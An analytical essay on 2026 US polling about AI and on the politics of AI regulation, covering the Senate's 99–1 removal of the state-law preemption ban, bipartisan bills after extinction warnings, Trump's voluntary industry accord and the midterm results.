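If Navigator had made the undecided 44 per cent choose in October and they had split evenly, the Democrats would have led by 54 to 45. If they had split 60 to 40 for the Republicans, the parties would have tied at about 49.5 per cent each. A poll that makes people choose therefore partly measures the guesses of people with no opinion, who may fall back on the party they usually prefer. On immigration, where the parties are much better known, only 20 per cent told Navigator they trusted neither or were unsure.

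Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. The 2-point Republican lead in the Times/Siena poll and the 5-point Democratic lead in Fox's are both within the margin of error, as is the difference between them. But chance is a poor explanation for the 11-point difference between the Times/Siena poll and Navigator's October poll, which had Democrats ahead by 9.

That difference has at least two other possible causes. Navigator's October report describes the Republican option as "Trump and Republicans", and 52 per cent of the same sample disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Adding his name may have put off people who would have picked Republicans alone. The other possible cause is timing. Times/Siena released its results on the morning after Trump's first hoax posts, so almost all its interviews must have taken place before voters could react to the posts. Both later polls favoured the Democrats,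 as one would expect if dismissing the danger had reduced trust in Republicans. An experiment that varied only whether the question named Trump could separate these explanations.

National averages also hide large differences by age and sex. In the Times/Siena poll, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women. A poll that includes slightly too many young women could easily turn a narrow Republican lead into a Democratic one.

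### September to October 2026

Navigator interviewed one sample of registered voters in September and a new one in October. Between the two polls, Republicans' net favourability towards AI recovered 16 points, from minus 1 to plus 15, which was close to its December level. The polls look like a natural test of whether Republicans followed Trump, but some of the change between them could be due to chance.

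To work out the sampling error, score each person +1 if they view AI favourably, −1 if unfavourably and 0 otherwise. The average score is the net favourability. If *p* is the favourable share, *q* the unfavourable share and *n* the number of Republicans in the sample, then

variance = (*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*

Each poll has about 1,000 respondents, according to Navigator Research (2026). Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 37 per cent of AP-NORC's May sample and 43 per cent of adults in Pew Research Center's *Political party affiliation* (2026), so 400 is a reasonable estimate for *n*, the number of them in each poll.

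September: (0.47 + 0.48 − 0.01²) / 400 ≈ 0.00237

October: (0.54 + 0.39 − 0.15²) / 400 ≈ 0.00227

Standard error of the change: √(0.00237 + 0.00227) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points

The margin of error is about twice that, or 13 points, so the true change was probably between 3 and 29 points. On this calculation, Republicans did warm to AI, though perhaps only slightly. Using 370 or 430 Republicans instead of 400 makes little difference.

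But the formula assumes a simple random sample, and pollsters have to weight their samples to match the population, which adds error. AP-NORC's margin for its 412 Republicans was 5.9 points, compared with 4.8 for a simple random sample of that size. If weighting has a similar effect on Navigator's polls, the margin for the change grows to about 16 points, as large as the change itself. Navigator's December poll also used an online panel that people had chosen to join, and no formula fully captures the error in that method.

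The fall of 18 points from December to September and the rise of 16 from September to October also call for caution because both depend on the same September sample. If that sample happened to include too many Republicans who disliked AI, it would have produced a false fall and then a false recovery. Navigator's October report also singled out Republicans and older men because they viewed AI more favourably than Americans overall. Groups chosen for a high score in one poll tend to have scored high partly by chance, which could exaggerate these groups' rise since September.

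If the change was real, Trump's posts are only one possible cause. He also held a summit with technology executives, where he argued that AI companies should "self-regulate". By early October the warnings were several weeks old. Navigator seems to have finished its September interviews on the 14th, six days after Coxon resigned and two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. For its "before" poll, it may therefore have interviewed Republicans when they were more alarmed than usual. The midterm campaign was also entering its last weeks, when people tend to return to their party's position on many issues. Greater use of AI is an unlikely cause, since 55 per cent of Americans used it weekly in September and 56 per cent in October.

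If Republicans were following Trump, they should have moved more than everyone else. Net favourability among all Americans rose by 10 points, from minus 9 to plus 1. If 40 per cent of the sample were Republicans, that implies a rise of about 6 points among everyone else, and so about 10 points more among Republicans. But the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points, even before weighting. The polls are consistent with a large effect of Trump's posts on Republicans, or with a general recovery that was similar among Republicans and everyone else.

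A panel could have given a clearer answer. It questions the same people twice, so a change between polls can't come from sampling different Republicans. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults about AI in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in its previous wave in February and March. If people's two answers had a correlation of 0.6, the standard error in the calculation above would fall from 6.8 to 4.3 points, and a 16-point change would be hard to dismiss as sampling error.

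Republicans' support for regulating AI was no lower in October than ten months earlier, however their feelings about AI changed. The recovery does not seem to have started a lasting change in public opinion across the country. On 9 December, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that more Americans were worried that AI was moving too fast, and that young adults drove a rise in concern about the environment and education.

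### Fear without priority

When *The Argument* polled voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who expected it and did rank AI that highly. So roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction prioritised AI, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. The figures are rounded and the first group is small, but they suggest that expecting extinction had hardly any influence on whether people treated AI as a leading issue.

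Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would change this. Alternatively, people may expect extinction in a century rather than this decade, or think that no politician could prevent it. Some may have said "likely" without giving it much thought. The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far, since someone can care a great deal about AI and still put it third, behind rent and a parent's medical bills.

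The public has come to see AI as a higher priority since then. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. This rise is too steady and too large to be chance, and no other issue on the list grew as much during the year. Navigator's figures include people who rank AI third, fourth or fifth, but *The Argument*'s don't, so its 6 per cent can't be compared directly with Navigator's 21 per cent.

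Between September and October, after weeks of heavy coverage, more people wanted politicians to deal with AI, even though their opinion of it had improved. This is the pattern agenda-setting would produce. Coverage of the extinction warnings can't be the only cause, because the figure had already begun to rise by August, when data centres were a campaign issue. In October, AI was still only level with crime and taxes, and three times as many people, 61 per cent, chose inflation and the cost of living.

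## What happened to bipartisan AI policy

Partisan media do not seem to have stopped any bipartisan AI law that was about to pass. Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI, but it did not pass one in 2023 or 2024 either, when the two parties talked about AI in similar ways. Since then, Republicans have fought mostly with each other over AI bills. President Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026 probably made it harder for Republicans to support AI rules. AI could still become an ordinary partisan dispute after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

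### The ban that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority, and Republicans had 53 senators. According to Woolf, the ban went in so quietly that opposition built only after the House had voted. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene said she hadn't known it was there and would have voted no. The House had passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, so her vote alone could have defeated it.

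State Republicans objected next. Angela Paxton, a state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI-related harms. The ban would have undone it, and the Texas legislature would not meet again for two years. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders. They said they supported the budget bill and Trump's ambitions for AI, but not the ban, which would take away their power to protect their citizens. On air, Steve Bannon, Joe Rogan and Theo Von criticised the ban.

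In the Senate, Josh Hawley was among the first to oppose the ban, and his fellow Republicans Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also rebelled. Ted Cruz, who strongly supported the ban, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened it to five years and added some exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office. At about one in the morning, Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 to 1.

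The 99–1 vote makes senators look more united on letting states regulate AI than they were. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban, because by then, one lobbyist told Woolf, everyone had realised it didn't have the votes. The real margin may have been small. If all 47 Democrats and allied independents had voted to remove the ban, along with Hawley, Paul and Johnson, the result would have been a 50–50 tie, and a tied amendment normally fails. Blackburn would have been the 51st vote. Other Republicans had doubts too, so the margin was probably a little wider.

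### Hosts, governors and senators

Bannon's intervention is the best evidence that a broadcaster affected the outcome, because it came at the right moment and concerned Blackburn, a senator whose vote mattered. But she had other reasons to back out of the deal. The ban threatened Tennessee's law protecting musicians from AI imitations, and 17 governors from her own party had opposed it. Other people were also contacting her office, so she could have abandoned the deal without hearing from Bannon.

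Bannon's audience may have made his contact with her office more effective, because a senator has to consider what he will say about her the next morning. There is less evidence that Rogan or Von influenced a vote. Senate offices' call records might show whether their listeners called after the episodes, but nobody seems to have published any.

Republican governors and state legislators had a more obvious influence than the hosts. They stood to lose state laws, they put their objections in writing, and their party made it difficult to dismiss the opposition as left-wing. The hosts probably added pressure to a revolt already under way.

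### Preemption after the vote

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in Congress in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. Trump then signed his executive order of December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told officials to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president can't repeal state laws, so Trump used the order mostly to threaten states and ask Congress for a national framework. The proposed framework would not override state child safety laws.

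In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations for that framework, which again combined preemption with protections for children. The exception for children was a sensible concession to those who had defeated the ban in 2025, but it did not settle what states could do about catastrophic risks.

Republicans in Utah and Florida disagreed over that kind of state power. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed making developers of the most powerful models publish plans for safety and child protection. The White House told Utah lawmakers in February 2026 that it opposed the bill outright, and the bill did not pass. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" and argued that an executive order could not override state law. The state Senate passed a version of his proposal, but the House, also under Republican control, did not take it up in the regular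 session.

Republicans dominate both legislatures, so Democratic opposition can't explain either failure. The White House may have been more persuasive in Utah than in the U.S. Senate, though bills also fail for many local reasons. These disputes fit poorly with the idea that AI policy stalls because the parties can't agree.

### What divided state legislatures

The best source for a longer view of how legislators divide over AI is the study by Jacobson and colleagues, which covers laws passed from 2019 to 2022. They combined a survey of state legislators, taken in late 2021 and early 2022, with the hearings, speeches and votes on AI laws in three states.

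The survey found broad agreement on principles. Ninety-six per cent of the 129 respondents supported careful management of AI, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed more over the form of regulation, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans preferring formal government rules. Fifty-three per cent of Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and 8 per cent wanted the industry to regulate itself. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so the 6-point gap on risks could easily be due to chance, but the 29-point gap on formal rules is too large for that.

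The laws show what happened when legislators had to choose.

| Law | Main subject of the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: an amendment to that law | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
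| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party lines |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Accuracy, bias and privacy | Support from both parties |

Jacobson and colleagues use these cases to explain four possible triggers of partisan conflict. The first is how people define the problem. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents called it a solution in search of a problem. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, began to stress that nobody could see how the software weighed each fact about a defendant. He agreed to drop the bias requirement, and the bill then passed unanimously.

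The second trigger is the policy tool. In Illinois, a requirement to tell applicants about AI seemed harmless to both parties. Two years later, some Republicans withheld their support from a requirement to report data on race, even though it carried no penalty.

Who takes part in the debate can also divide legislators. In Colorado's insurance debate, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported restrictions on facial recognition and only two witnesses opposed them. Some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill, even though its pause on purchases by schools and the police was a significant restriction.

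Businesses can also support regulation. A trade group for companies that insure bail helped draft Idaho's law because software that recommends releasing defendants without bail threatens its members' income. Tennessee's musicians have a similar interest in regulation, since AI can imitate them.

The last trigger is the existing policy area that people attach the issue to. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a favourable one "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as policing, which helped keep it out of the usual fight over crime. The choice of policy area may also explain why Congress could pass the Take It Down Act in 2025. That law deals with sexual images published without consent, including AI deepfakes, so legislators could treat it as a law about abuse rather than about AI. Melania Trump endorsed it, and the House passed it by 409 votes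 to 2.

None of the triggers requires partisan media. Colorado's parties divided over an insurance bill in 2021, when talk shows gave AI little attention, because the bill fit into a much older argument about race and business. National hosts may strengthen such divisions by linking new bills to old arguments, but Jacobson and colleagues did not study that.

Four cases, all of them bills that passed, can't separate the effects of the four triggers or show how often partisan conflict stops a bill from passing. The laws also concerned ordinary uses of software, and a legislator who agreed that job applicants should know about AI might still oppose licences for companies that want to build superintelligence.

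### Republicans after the "hoax"

Republicans remained divided over AI risk after Trump called the danger a hoax. *Raw Story*, a left-leaning site that often summarises other outlets' reporting, covered both sides of the split. *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Reporters hadn't questioned all of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, so the number who do may be much higher. But saying that the risks are serious doesn't commit a lawmaker to supporting a bill.

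Others agreed with the president. According to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), published on 23 September, some Republicans dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Like the hosts of *All-In*, they seemed to trust the technology more than the companies that make it. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that the administration was also quietly divided over whether to rein in AI. Democrats generally favoured heavier regulation but also disagreed among themselves, according to Touchberry's *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (2026).

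The warnings briefly revived bipartisan work. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists several bills with a sponsor from each party. The table adds four proposals that came up on the Senate floor or at a rally in the same weeks.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What happened in September |
|---|---|---|
| Federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | They pressed leaders for a vote |
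| "Kill switch" that a person can activate | Nathaniel Moran (R), Ted Lieu (D) | Lieu promoted it in public |
| Frontier Act, a comprehensive AI law | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | They promoted it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (R) | Blocked in the Senate |
| Right to sue over AI deepfakes | Blackburn (R) | Cruz blocked it |
| AI safety bill | Mark Warner (D) | A Republican objection blocked it |
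| Ban on developing superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | They planned to introduce it |

Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that can pass a bill without a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) says he wanted the bill for safety reasons. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) presents the dispute as one between Republicans. Paul had also opposed the ban on state AI laws. Someone who distrusts federal power could reasonably object to Washington both overruling the states and controlling an off switch.

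Cruz shows more clearly that a politician who fears AI won't necessarily support an AI bill. In early September he called the risk "scary as hell". Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing *Politico*, reports that he single-handedly blocked Blackburn's deepfake bill on 30 September. He wasn't contradicting himself, because deepfakes and extinction are different harms.

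Party loyalty may have played a larger part in Warner's defeat, but senators were not refusing every bill sponsored by a Democrat. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and the tax service's treatment of customers. One Republican's objection also can't show what the other 52 thought, and a full Senate vote might have gone differently.

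The House did not hold a vote either. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that it would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election, although some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. He said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Because the speaker largely decides what the House votes on, a bill with many Republican supporters can fail without any of them having to vote against it.

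### One stage, two remedies

On 15 September, the day after Trump's posts, Sanders and Bannon spoke at the same event in Washington, the "Pro-Human Assembly". The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, organised the event to press Congress to move faster (Javaid, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*). Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

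*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology, and then regulate AI at home. A government could in principle do both, just as America and the Soviet Union restricted trade with each other while negotiating over missiles. But China would have less reason to sign a treaty with a country that was trying to cut off its access to technology, and Sanders's supporters might not accept Bannon's terms.

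Such a coalition can block a bill more easily than it can write one. In 2025, people who opposed the ban for different reasons could all vote to remove it. To write a new law, they would have to agree on who tests AI models, which models are tested, what happens when one fails, and whether states may go further. Bannon and Sanders could agree that technology companies have too much power and still disagree on the text of a bill.

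Sanders also called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" at the event. Many of his supporters would have enjoyed that, but the remark made it harder for Republicans in Congress to join him without seeming to attack the president. Hawley could make much the same case for regulation without that problem. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) reports that Hawley's "populist push" was exposing a split among Republicans in early October.

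### The summit and the new name

Trump met the leaders of the main AI companies at the White House on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he signed a voluntary agreement with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it.

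The accord is a concession from a president who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, because asking companies to audit their controls against a danger implies that it exists. It is also the weakest policy tool available, since a company that breaks it faces embarrassment, and perhaps an angry president, but no fine. Amodei said at the meeting that the risks were "very real" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country will stick to self-regulation. In the earlier survey of state legislators, only 8 per cent of Republicans preferred self-regulation.

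Johnson attended the meeting and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, explains that the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between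 two names, and the winner received 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes.

The order doesn't change any safety rules, but it could confuse the debate. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, which is what Sanders wants to ban. If officials use the same word for a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms, a ban on superintelligence will sound like a ban on all AI. The new name could also come to signal party loyalty, with Republican legislators saying "Super Intelligence" and Democrats saying "AI" before they discuss what a bill does.

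### Money and the midterms

The technology industry had been preparing for the midterms since August 2025. The backers of the two super PACs with $200 million in pledges included Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who later signed Trump's accord. At the September rally, Sanders challenged AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who wanted "serious guardrails". Groups that support safeguards were also spending, and some backed Republicans, which made AI regulation less likely to become a purely Democratic cause.

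*The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported on 2 October that industry leaders were also preparing for a Democratic Congress, despite their warm welcome at the White House. That gave them a reason to sign a voluntary accord while a friendly administration was writing the terms.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates from both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter *Transformer*, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring safety did well. The groups' results are weak evidence of what voters wanted, because a group can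 improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and the Democratic victory helped any group that had mostly backed Democrats.

At the start of December 2026, Republicans still control both houses, and none of the cross-party bills in the table has become law. From January, Johnson can no longer keep AI bills off the House floor. Lieu had already suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. But most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators if all of them vote, so Democrats will need support from Republicans such as Hawley and Blackburn.

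### Pressure or deadlock

Passing a law may require some political conflict. Legislators have little time, and an issue that nobody fights over can wait for years, as AI did in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 ban failed only after its opponents fought it publicly. After the September warnings, voters gave AI a higher priority, and Kennedy and Warner both tried to pass bills within weeks.

Solender points out that recent bipartisan laws have tended to follow crises. After the pandemic and the Capitol riot of January 2021, Congress passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. These examples leave out the crises after which Congress did nothing. The president at the time also wanted to sign those bills, whereas in September 2026 the president was denying that there was a crisis.

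A dispute between parties can even produce a law when one party controls the government. Colorado's insurance law passed on a party-line vote. In Congress, Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, using the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Rules on AI testing probably couldn't pass this way, because the procedure is meant for taxes and spending. A law that only one party supports also may not last. In 2025, Republicans cut back much of the climate law in the budget bill that had once included the ban on state AI laws.

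Politicisation is therefore a more plausible cause of deadlock for the next two years than for the last two. In 2025 and 2026, Republicans could disagree about AI without much damage to their standing in the party, and Congress still passed little. With Democrats running Congress, every major AI bill is likely to have Democratic leaders' support, and a Republican who votes for one may have to defend helping the other party.

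Democrats who want to pass a law could start with the September accord, which Trump has signed. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A bill that only codified those steps would disappoint Sanders and might not prevent a catastrophe. But Trump could sign it without admitting that he had been wrong about the hoax, and it would make outside audits compulsory.
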